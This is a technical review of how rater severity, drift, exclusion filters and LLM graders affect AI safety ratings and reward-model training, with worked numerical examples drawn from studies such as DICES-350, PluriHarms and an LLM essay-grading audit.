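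The exclusions affected some groups more than others. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, based on the difference between the original and final pools. They removed none of the 22 Latine raters, compared with 19 of the other 101. Men may have rushed more often, but the exclusions still left the pool less balanced than the researchers had recruited it to be.

Among the remaining raters, 33% of labels were "unsafe". Depending on how the 19 excluded raters had answered, the rate before the exclusions could have been from 28% to 43%. The researchers also released the excluded ratings, so anyone can calculate results with and without them.

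Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used those ratings to test automatic filters. They considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their requirements, DICES-350 and a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of whom its authors had labelled as spammers. They compared three ways of ranking raters:

- average kappa with the other raters
- CrowdTruth, which scores raters by agreement but makes allowance for ambiguous items
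- MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each rater answers properly rather than spamming

On DICES-350, treating every rater as genuine would be correct for 85% of them. Kappa and MACE were more accurate than this only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and were most accurate when they removed 2–4%. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. As the filters removed more people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters.

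Most of the spammers gave a mix of answers much like other raters', but the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. On DICES-350, this is partly true by definition, because raters could be excluded for giving every conversation the same label.

Fleisig and colleagues also added artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer. MACE identified all of them on DICES-350, while CrowdTruth and kappa did badly. The kappa result is odd, because a rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with any rater whose answers vary, and so should rank near the bottom. Kappa is undefined between two raters who both always give that same answer, so the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs. The researchers recommend using timing and known-answer questions as well as labels to detect spammers.

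### The PluriHarms filter and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They discuss these ratings as evidence about preference data, although the ratings are of the harmfulness of single prompts.

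The filter kept the more consistent half of the raters. The researchers then drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to an appendix, panels from the consistent half gave a different label than panels drawn from all raters for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so for 11 (7.3%). Only the sum, 28 prompts or 18.7%, comes close to the published 18.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the published figure is that sum, it combines two opposite filters, and removing the inconsistent raters changed only 11.3% of the labels.

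The paper also describes the 13-point gap between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but keeping either half alone changes the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Even 11.3% would be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, with 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels, and a small change in the panel can easily reverse a narrow majority. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if they removed a random half of the raters, a comparison that would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

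Their measure of inconsistency also doesn't require anyone to change an answer. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it is

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all themes. But the prompts within a theme range from mild to serious. A rater who scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ in severity could look inconsistent, while one who gives them all 80 looks very consistent. The filter may therefore have removed some of the most attentive raters.

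Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics, experience of online abuse and other traits, but the effects were close to zero, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire. The variance between themes (0.036) was over four times the variance between raters (0.008), so clearer instructions for the difficult themes might help more than removing raters. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

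### How a quality filter removes a minority view

Suppose 100 raters label 100 responses. Seventy responses are harmless, 10 are openly abusive, and 20 contain an insult that only members of one community recognise. Fifteen raters belong to that community, 5 click "safe" every time, and the other 80 recognise only the open abuse. A filter ranks the raters by how often they match the majority label.

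| Raters | Number | Match the majority on |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise only open abuse | 80 | 100 responses |
| Always click "safe" | 5 | 90 responses |
| Recognise the community's insult | 15 | 80 responses |

Removing the lowest 15% of raters removes everyone who understood the insult and keeps all five raters who weren't reading. The share of raters who object to the insult falls from 15% to zero, and agreement rises, so the filter appears to have worked. Using the ten openly abusive responses as known-answer items would have identified the five careless raters without removing anyone else.

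More elaborate models can also mistake good raters from a minority for poor ones. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports simulations in which standard item response models do this. The paper's own model is better at separating systematic disagreement from spam, but it overestimates disagreement when there is very little and underestimates it when there is a lot. Some items may also have too few minority raters to tell systematic disagreement from spam.

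If the ratings are meant to measure breaches of a policy, the developer can decide whether the insult breaks the policy and retrain the raters who got it wrong. If they are meant to measure a population's views, the developer should screen out raters using evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as impossibly fast responses or failed attention checks.

In either case, the developer should write down the checks, the cut-offs and the review procedure before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to keep adjusting the filter until the safety rate looks good. Publishing the safety rate with and without the excluded raters lets readers judge how much it depends on the filter.

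### Replacing a rater

A replacement rater brings a new severity, and a developer can separate its effect on scores from that of a change in the responses only if the old and new raters score some of the same items. Anchor items, which earlier raters have already scored, provide this overlap. The new rater scores them without seeing the earlier scores.

Suppose that in March one rater scores 200 responses from version 1 of a chatbot on a safety scale from 1 to 7, and then leaves. In June, a new rater scores 200 responses from version 2. The new rater also scores 40 of the version 1 responses, chosen at random.

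| Responses | Old rater's average | New rater's average |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (March) | 4.8 | – |
| Version 2 (June) | – | 5.5 |
| 40 anchor items from March | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The new rater scored the same anchor items 0.9 points higher than the old rater did, which is more than the apparent 0.7-point rise in the safety score from version 1 to version 2. On the old rater's scale, version 2 would score 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6, which is 0.2 points below version 1's 4.8.

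The correction has its own error. If the noise in each rating has a variance of 1, the anchor difference has a standard error of √(2/40) = 0.22. With an item variance of 0.5, the corrected change has a standard error of about 0.23. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.3, so the data don't show that version 2 is worse, but they rule out an improvement of 0.7. If the new rater rescored all 200 March responses, the old rater's scores would cancel out and the standard error would be 0.12.

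If the developer picks as anchors only responses that the old rater scored very low, the new rater's scores will tend to be higher just because some of the old scores were low by chance. The anchors should also cover the whole range of quality, since a new rater may be lenient about mild insults but strict about weapons. A developer who didn't plan for the change can still collect anchors after the old rater has left if the original responses and scores are on file. An automated grader that replaces a person must also score some of the responses that the person scored.

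### Detecting drift

Hidden repeats of old items can also reveal drift in raters who stay. With the same noise as above, if each rater scores 20 repeats, the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.32 points for one rater and 0.10 for the average of ten raters. Drift shared by the whole team is therefore easier to detect this way than one rater's drift.

Repeats are much less useful for rare labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters labelled "not this but that" contrasts in research papers and could mark them as annoying. Each rater had 80 hidden repeats. The first rater kept the same label on 61 of them and the second on 67. The second rater marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Only two of that rater's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it,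 which is too few to confirm drift. Even if every repeat had spanned the two batches, a rise of that size would have changed only about four of the 80 labels. Part of the rise may also come from differences between the items in the batches.

The second rater's rate was flat within each batch, so the change doesn't look like fatigue building up over a session. According to the paper, the random order of the items protects comparisons between types of paper better than the overall rate of "annoying". In a red-team project, random order likewise protects the difference between two systems' attack success rates, but not either rate itself.

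### Fatigue and exposure to harmful content

The CIFAR-10H worker whose accuracy fell in the second half of the session may have been tired, but accuracy can fall for other reasons, and the partial recovery doesn't fit steady fatigue. The evidence that distressing content affects raters is weaker. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence that preference raters' mental state changed during their work, or that such a change entered any model's training data.

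They distinguish two ways this could happen. Raters may carry strain over from content moderation to preference work, which would make labels depend on their previous assignments. Or the preference work may itself include conversations about abuse and suicide, in which case labels would change within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

The main prediction is that raters who have seen more distressing content will increasingly prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation. In one of the paper's illustrations, strain affects 20% of the labels and makes the comforting response 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen in those labels. Preferences that would have split 50–50 then split 53–47 in its favor.

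An auditor could test this by looking for raters whose preferences shift during sessions, or for many raters whose preferences shift together after a change in their work. If labels stay stable once the auditor adjusts for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Only developers and their contractors hold the records required for the test of exposure.

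Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a clear correlation wouldn't establish that exposure caused the change. Raters with more exposure may be doing different tasks. They may also have learned what people in distress find helpful, in which case their new preferences could be better than their old ones. A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning when each rater works on distressing material and having all raters judge the same neutral and emotional pairs before and after.

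### Whether to rate earlier work again

When a rater has drifted or been removed, the developer must decide whether to correct or replace the ratings already collected. If the rater has only become stricter or more lenient by a steady amount, the developer can use anchor items to correct the old ratings and keep them. If the rater had stopped reading the items, no correction can recover the missing judgements, so someone else has to rate those items.

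A random sample can show whether all of a rater's work needs to be checked again. Suppose a careless rater labelled 2,000 responses safe, and a reliable colleague checks a random 100 of them and finds 3 unsafe. The best estimate is that the rater missed 60 unsafe responses, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 170. If the published safety rate is based on 50 known unsafe responses, the developer should have all 2,000 checked. If the careless rater also labelled responses from a comparison system, those need the same check, or the recheck will make only the first system look worse.

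## Replacing human raters with language models

When an automated grader replaces a human rater, anchor items show how much stricter or more lenient it is, but not whether its judgements are as good. The developer also needs evidence that, for each kind of harm, the grader's scores track the target quantity about as well as a person's do, and that its grading will stay consistent over time.

### The alternative annotator test

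*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model matches a group of raters at least as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater, A.
2. On each item, compare how well A and the grader match the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
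4. The grader beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 responses the grader comes closer to the other raters 6 times, A comes closer 10 times, and they tie on the rest. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 90% and A's is 94%, and the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 4 points. With ε at 0.1, the value that Calderon and colleagues use for crowd workers, the grader narrowly fails to beat A (p = 0.07). With ε at 0.2, their value for experts, it beats A easily. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, but a developer replacing chemists in a weapons evaluation may want a smaller one.

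When harm is rare, the basic test can also pass a grader that never detects it. Suppose 2 of 100 responses are unsafe, and each of three raters flags both but also raises four false alarms, all on different responses. A grader that always answers "safe" does worse than rater A on the two unsafe responses, better on A's four false alarms, and the same on the other 94. The same holds for the other two raters, so the grader beats all three with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for imbalanced labels, which safety work will usually need.

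They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None passed on the tenth, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, a task close to preference labelling. A model that passed overall could still fail on particular criteria. When the models judged emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but on four of the ten criteria none of them did.

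*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same raters label all the items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%. The grader that always answers "safe" would fail because it would lower alpha from 0.29 to about 0.13, which is more than the permitted drop of 0.07.

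Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 when each model used the best of up to five methods, but choosing the best method on the same items gives a weak grader extra chances to pass. One dataset of photographs had known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate on it as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

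On DICES-350, four models passed when compared with the whole rater pool. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Human agreement in this dataset is 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. When agreement falls below an alpha of 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the raters. In the earlier example of coded slurs, raters D and E missed the slurs and F caught them. In the alternative annotator test, a model that also misses the slurs ties with D and E and beats F, while a model that catches every slur only ties with all three.

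### Rater equivalence

A developer may also want to know how many human raters it takes to match a grader. Resnick and colleagues define a grader's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest panel of people that predicts another rater's label as well as the grader does.

Take a set of responses on which people always split 80–20, half of them mostly judged unsafe and half mostly judged safe.

| Who predicts another rater's label | How often they match |
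|---|---|
| One rater | 68.0% |
| Majority of three raters | 73.8% |
| Majority of five raters | 76.5% |
| Automated grader | 75.0% |

The grader's match rate of 75% is above the 68% that a single person achieves and below the 80% maximum possible here. If ties in a panel of four are settled by a coin toss, the grader's rater equivalence is about 4.4, meaning that it performs about as well as a panel with four people on some items and five on others.

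Resnick and colleagues warn that combining the panel's labels poorly lowers the panel's score and so inflates the grader's rater equivalence. They recommend scoring the grader against one rater at a time and averaging the results. If 60% of people call a response unsafe, a grader that labels it unsafe agrees with 60% of them, but it would score nearly 100% against a large panel's majority vote.

This reasoning suits ratings that should represent people's views. When raters are instead applying a written policy, agreement with them can be a misleading measure of a grader's accuracy. If human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect grader matches them on 90% of items. A grader that repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own also matches them on 90%, but is right only 80% of the time. Resnick and colleagues think few tasks combine objective answers that can't be observed with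 errors that do equal harm whether the item is obvious or subtle. Identifying dangerous chemistry instructions comes close to meeting these conditions, because a working recipe is just as harmful when most raters fail to recognise it. The developer should pay specialists to establish the correct labels for some of the responses, and test the grader against those labels.

### Nine models on a human hate-speech scale

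A language model can rank items much as people do but rate them far more strictly. *Rating the Raters* tests for this with the social media comments that Kennedy and colleagues had used to estimate raters' severity. The study used a Rasch model, kept the comments' positions on the human scale fixed, and estimated how severe nine language models were compared with the human raters.

All nine models were more severe than the median human rater, meaning they flagged hateful features more readily. These estimates use only 70 comments, though each has more than 200 human ratings. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag these features less readily (r = 0.52).

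The researchers also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The two scales differed more at the severe end, where comments had to be more extreme before the models recorded dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. Yet all nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall strictness predicted. If a developer corrected for a model's overall strictness by subtracting one number, the model would record even less violence.

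The models also used some answer scales badly. Each step from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than the last, but for dehumanisation, violence and genocide the steps were out of order, so some of the middle answers didn't mark distinct levels of hatefulness. The models still agreed closely about violence (alpha 0.76), because raters who misuse a scale in the same way agree with each other. The problem may not be specific to models. On the human scale, the answers to these three questions had already been merged into two categories because the finer divisions hadn't worked well for people either.

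Severity also depended on the prompt and the subject. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful answer, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. All nine models were stricter about comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally more lenient about comments about gay people. A grader with this pattern could make a system whose failures mostly concern Muslims look worse than one whose failures mostly concern gay people.

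### Twelve models grading essays

The largest differences in severity between models come from a study in education. *LLM Judges as Raters* is a preregistered audit of 12 models, each of which graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points. The two models' correlations with the human scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53), so a developer choosing by correlation wouldn't have noticed the difference in severity.

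Overall differences between graders accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores. Differences in how graders judged particular essays accounted for another 14.3%, and variation between runs of the same model for 7.8%. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15–33% of it. A range across 11 models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the models.

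The audit is a preprint by one author, whose own records are the only evidence of when the plan was fixed. The Brazilian human scores came from essay-correction websites, with no information about individual raters, so it is unclear how strict the models were compared with trained examiners. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores, because all the models graded the same essays.

Applying these numbers to safety grading would be a mistake. They didn't carry over well even from one essay task to another. Rewording the English instructions considerably changed how the models ranked in severity, and asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some models harsher and others more lenient. The models also had to answer in at most 100 tokens (word fragments), which left no room to reason before scoring. A grader that checks a response against a detailed policy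 and answers yes or no may vary less, but safety grading involves problems that essay grading mostly doesn't, such as rare harms and responses containing text that could manipulate the grader.

The more general findings probably do carry over. The hate-speech study also found that models can rank items well while being more or less severe than people. Reversing the order of the questions changed some models' severity, though the study didn't test different wordings. A developer should therefore measure the grader's severity on the actual safety task before publishing an absolute rate.

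Subtracting a model's average offset removes only part of its error. In the audit, using 100 human-scored essays to correct each model reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Before correction, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

### Repeated runs and panels of models

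Running a grader several times and averaging the scores makes the result more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, yet its scores were the furthest from the human ones. Much of the variation between runs came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, one model gave the same scores every time.

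The audit's variance figures show how little repetition can achieve. One run's score typically differs from the average of all the graders by

√(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) ≈ 98 points

The terms are the variances for overall severity, severity that depends on the essay topic, reactions to particular essays, and noise between runs. Repeating the runs indefinitely would remove only the last term and leave about 88 points.

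Using several models doesn't remove a severity they share. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human scores, and the average of all 12 would still be nearly 90 points too low. In the hate-speech study, all nine models were stricter than the median person, so a vote among them would be too. Models may also make mistakes on the same items. Kohli found that nine models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

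This also limits what passing a replacement test can justify. Omar and colleagues replace one human rating out of three, and Calderon and colleagues compare the model with one person at a time. Neither result supports replacing all three people with three copies of the model, because the copies would agree almost perfectly and make the same mistakes.

### When the model version changes

A new version of a model should count as a new rater, even if the company presents it as an upgrade. *LLM Judges as Raters* includes five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, and severity changed in all five.

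| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | 71 points lower |

Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher, so a developer can't predict the next change from the last one. Some providers also update a model without changing its name. The developer should use a dated, fixed version where the provider offers one, and regularly have the model regrade the same set of responses to check for changes. In the audit, comparing versions on 20 essays would usually have detected four of the five changes, but the fifth, a 19-point change, would have required about 100 essays.

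The check needs more items when safety labels are yes or no, as they often are. Suppose the old and new versions both grade 300 stored transcripts. The new version flags 16 that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one flagged. The measured rate of unsafe responses rises by 4 percentage points (standard error 1.5), although the responses are the same. Human raters should label the 20 disputed transcripts to see which version was right, along with a random sample of the others, since both versions may have made the same mistakes.

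If the developer has kept the old responses, the new version of an automated grader can regrade them all more cheaply than a person could, and every system in the comparison then has the same grader. If the developer kept only the old scores, the new version can't regrade the responses, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version. One of the 12 models became unavailable during the audit. A change to the grading prompt calls for the same check, because rewording the instructions or reordering the questions can also change the grader's severity.

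### Full replacement, human review and mixed panels

A developer can have a language model grader label every response, have people review the responses it flags, or use it as one rater on a panel with people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are unsafe. The grader and each person catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Human ratings needed | Measured unsafe rate (true rate 2%) | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses counted as unsafe |
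|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0 | 6.7% | 20 | 490 |
| One person reviews each flag | 670 | 1.9% | 38 | 25 |
| Majority of two people and the grader | 20,000 | 2.7% | 6 | 71 |

Used alone, the grader is as good as any single human rater, but it still more than triples the measured unsafe rate. Full replacement makes most sense for frequent internal tests that compare similar systems and include regular human checks. It is a poor way to estimate the rate of a rare harm for publication unless the developer corrects for the grader's errors.

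Human review of the flagged responses removes most false alarms with little work. The measured rate of 1.9% is close to the truth only because the number of unsafe responses missed nearly equals the number of safe ones counted as unsafe. Reviewers can find unsafe responses that the grader passed only if they check some of the unflagged ones. If they check a random 500 of the 9,330 unflagged responses and find nothing unsafe, about 56 could still be unsafe (the upper end of a 95% interval). Mixing the sampled responses with the flagged ones, unmarked, also makes it harder for reviewers to simply follow the grader.

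The mixed panel misses the fewest unsafe responses but needs two people for every item. It also does better when there is a harm that the grader never recognises. Human review of the grader's flags would miss every example of that harm, while the two people on the panel would outvote the grader whenever both noticed it, which would happen 81% of the time. None of these arrangements will help if the people miss the harm too.

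When ratings are meant to measure a population's views, the developer should not count a model's ratings among them. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 59% of raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. If a third of the ratings came from a model that rated the reply safe, that share would fall to about 39% without anyone's opinion having changed. The developer can still use a model to choose which responses people should rate.

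## Correcting training labels and reward models

The simplest way to keep rater severity out of training data is to have one person judge both responses in a pair, so that the rater's severity cancels out. If the developer instead builds pairs from different raters' scores, severity can distort the preference. For example, if a harsh rater gives response A a 4 and a lenient rater gives response B a 5, B is recorded as the preferred response, even if the harsh rater would have given it a 3.

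Severity also affects reward models that learn to predict scores rather than choices. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) includes such models, trained on raters' scores from 1 to 5. A developer who trains on scores should adjust them for severity first, or use only pairs in which the same person scored both responses.

Even when one person judges both responses, raters still differ in how consistently they choose and in what they value.

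### Raters who differ in consistency

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters are equally likely to pick the better response. Liu and colleagues describe a version with one extra number per rater:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j (r_A − r_B))

β_j measures how closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. A rater with a β of 0 is tossing a coin, and one with a very high β nearly always picks the response with the higher reward.

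An ordinary reward model has no such term and is trained on all raters' choices together. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled win probability as the average of the raters' individual probabilities. Suppose all raters agree on the true rewards, but half have a β of 2 and half have a β of 0.5. The last column below shows the reward gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), that an ordinary model infers from the pooled win probability p.

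| True gap | Raters with β = 2 pick the better response | Raters with β = 0.5 do | Pooled share | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 3.72 |

Pooling reduces a reward gap of 3 to 2.28, whereas the gap would grow to 3.32 if pooling only stretched the rewards by a factor of 1.11. The consistent raters are already almost unanimous at a gap of 3, so any further increase shows up only in the inconsistent raters' choices.

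The compression also affects the trained model. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result of reinforcement learning, in which the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose τ is 1 and the original model gives an unsafe response 10% of the time and a safe one otherwise. The trained model would give the unsafe response 0.55% of the time with the true gap of 3, and 1.1% of the time with the recovered gap of 2.28. A developer could correct a uniform change in the gaps' scale by changing τ, but not a compression that affects large gaps more than small ones.

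The pooled choices don't fit any single set of rewards either. If A is 1.5 points better than B and B is 1.5 points better than C, the pooled choices imply a gap of 1.49 for each of those pairs, but only 2.28 between A and C. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons learns a gap of 1.32 for each of the first two pairs and 2.65 between A and C.

The responses in these examples stay in the right order, but the order can reverse when different raters see different material. Suppose specialists with a β of 2 compare responses that differ only in accuracy, and crowd workers with a β of 0.5 compare responses that differ only in tone. The reward model learns to count a point of accuracy as 2 and a point of tone as 0.5. A response that is one point more accurate than another and two points worse in tone should score a point lower, but it scores a point higher.

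Estimating β for each rater removes the distortion. In the first row of the table, the consistent raters' share implies that β times the gap is 2, and the other raters' share implies 0.5. The developer can estimate only these products, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the choices unchanged. Requiring the two βs to multiply to 1 fixes the scale, so the gap is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in the first row and √(6 × 1.5) = 3 in the second. The specialists and crowd workers would need to judge some of the same pairs, or the developer couldn't tell a high β from large gaps between the responses.

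With many raters, the developer can alternate between fitting the rewards with the βs held fixed and fitting the βs with the rewards held fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a method, with consistency depending on information about the context. It also calculates a margin of error for each reward, so the developer can choose cautiously among several responses by taking the one whose reward has the highest lower bound.

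One β per rater may be too simple. Liu and colleagues note that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Earlier methods reviewed in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) vary β with the rater's expertise, the type of feedback or the estimated difficulty of the task. Each refinement leaves fewer choices for estimating each β. A rater who has judged only five pairs and picked the higher-reward response every time has an infinite estimated β, so these models need partial pooling.

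### Raters who differ in values

A β can't represent differences in what raters prefer. Suppose half of the raters think a blunt refusal is two points better than a sympathetic one, and the other half think the reverse. The pooled share is 50%, so the reward model scores the two refusals equally, as it would if every rater were indifferent between them.

If the data record who made each choice, repeated comparisons will show that each rater leans firmly one way, but they may not reveal the full range of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, finite data from pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed to do so.

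A model can also learn how each rater tends to label. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave a text classifier two embeddings (learned lists of numbers) for each rater. The first is unique to the rater. The second is the average of the embeddings of the labels the rater gave to other items, so it reflects how often the rater uses each label. The classifier adds both to its representation of the text, with a weight that depends on the text, and then predicts that rater's label.

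They tested this on eight existing datasets, five of which had more than 50 raters. The table shows how often one of their classifiers, BERT base, predicted a rater's exact label on those five.

| Dataset | Known raters, text only | Known raters, both embeddings | New raters, text only | New raters, both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 69.9% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
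| Humour | 54.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Inference between sentences | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 37.9% |

The gain for known raters was large on sentiment and very small on hate speech, the dataset closest to safety work. Some of the gain on sentiment probably comes from learning how each person uses the five-point scale. For new raters, the embeddings did not help and sometimes made results worse. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few examples of their preferences.

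Unlike these classifiers, which predict labels rather than preferences, a reward model with rater embeddings would require the developer to choose whose rewards to average and how to weight them. The model would give a separate reward for each rater, but a chatbot that serves the public needs a single one. The choice depends on the target quantity. Averaging over the existing rater pool would make the result depend on who happened to be recruited.

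### Soft labels

A majority vote turns a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split into the same training label. A soft label instead records the share of raters who preferred A. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true probability of preferring A, which can come from raters' votes or from an AI system's scores. If c is that share, the loss for the pair is

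−[c log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − c) log(1 − σ(r_A − r_B))]

The loss with soft labels is smallest when the reward gap equals ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the majority's share of the votes. That gap is 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and 1.39 for a 4–1 vote. With a majority label, training would keep increasing the gap in both cases, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. *Diverging Preferences* also tries using every rater's choice as a separate training example, which has the same effect as soft labels except that pairs with more ratings count for more.

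Soft labels need no information about who the raters were, so they are the easiest of these methods to apply to public data. With few raters, they give only a crude estimate of how opinion is split. If 70% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will all pick A 34% of the time, and a majority will pick B 22% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry model also can't distinguish a trivial difference between responses from a divisive one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. A 60–40 split among raters produces the same gap of 0.41 whether the responses are nearly identical or one of them offends a large minority.

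Their alternative gives each response a mean reward and a spread. Pairwise choices can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels for whether a response passes each of two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "excellent", and rewards follow a normal distribution. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 16% find it excellent, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2, and nearly twice as many people find the response unacceptable, which matters to a developer who cares about safety.

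In the experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models or automated graders, not from people, so it is less clear that the learned spread measures human disagreement.

### Weighting labels by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to raters whose choices seem reliable, whereas soft labels count every rater equally. It applies this weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO.

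1. Record each vote as "A", "tie" or "B", and fit a Dawid-Skene model with these three classes to find the most probable true preference for each pair.
2. Drop the pairs whose most probable class is "tie".
3. Calculate each rater's reliability, which is the average of the rater's chances of being right when the truth is "A", "tie" and "B".
4. For each remaining pair, add up the reliabilities of the raters who chose A and of those who chose B, ignoring ties, and convert the totals into shares p and 1 − p.
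5. Calculate the consistency s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote.
6. Multiply the pair's loss by ½(tanh(s) + 1).

Suppose two raters with reliabilities of 0.7 choose A, and one with a reliability of 0.4 chooses B. Then p is 0.78 and the pair's weight is 0.62. If all three were equally reliable, the weight would be 0.54. The last step narrows the range of weights, because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is only 0.76. An evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous pair has 0.88, so the split pair still counts 57% as much as the unanimous one.

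Dropping ties has a larger effect. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, 12% of the pairs were ties when every rater counted equally, and 29% were ties after the Dawid-Skene step. In HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%.

Most of the MultiPref raters had reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, close to the 0.33 that someone answering without reading would get. Huang and colleagues found that most of these low-scoring raters had labelled very few pairs. If none of a rater's few pairs was truly a tie, for example, a third of the reliability score is based on no data. A developer who used these scores unadjusted would give raters less weight because they had labelled few pairs. Partial pooling would pull these scores towards the average of 0.65.

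Huang and colleagues also say that the scores account for the difficulty of the pairs. But the model has no term for difficulty, so a rater who receives harder pairs will probably look less reliable.

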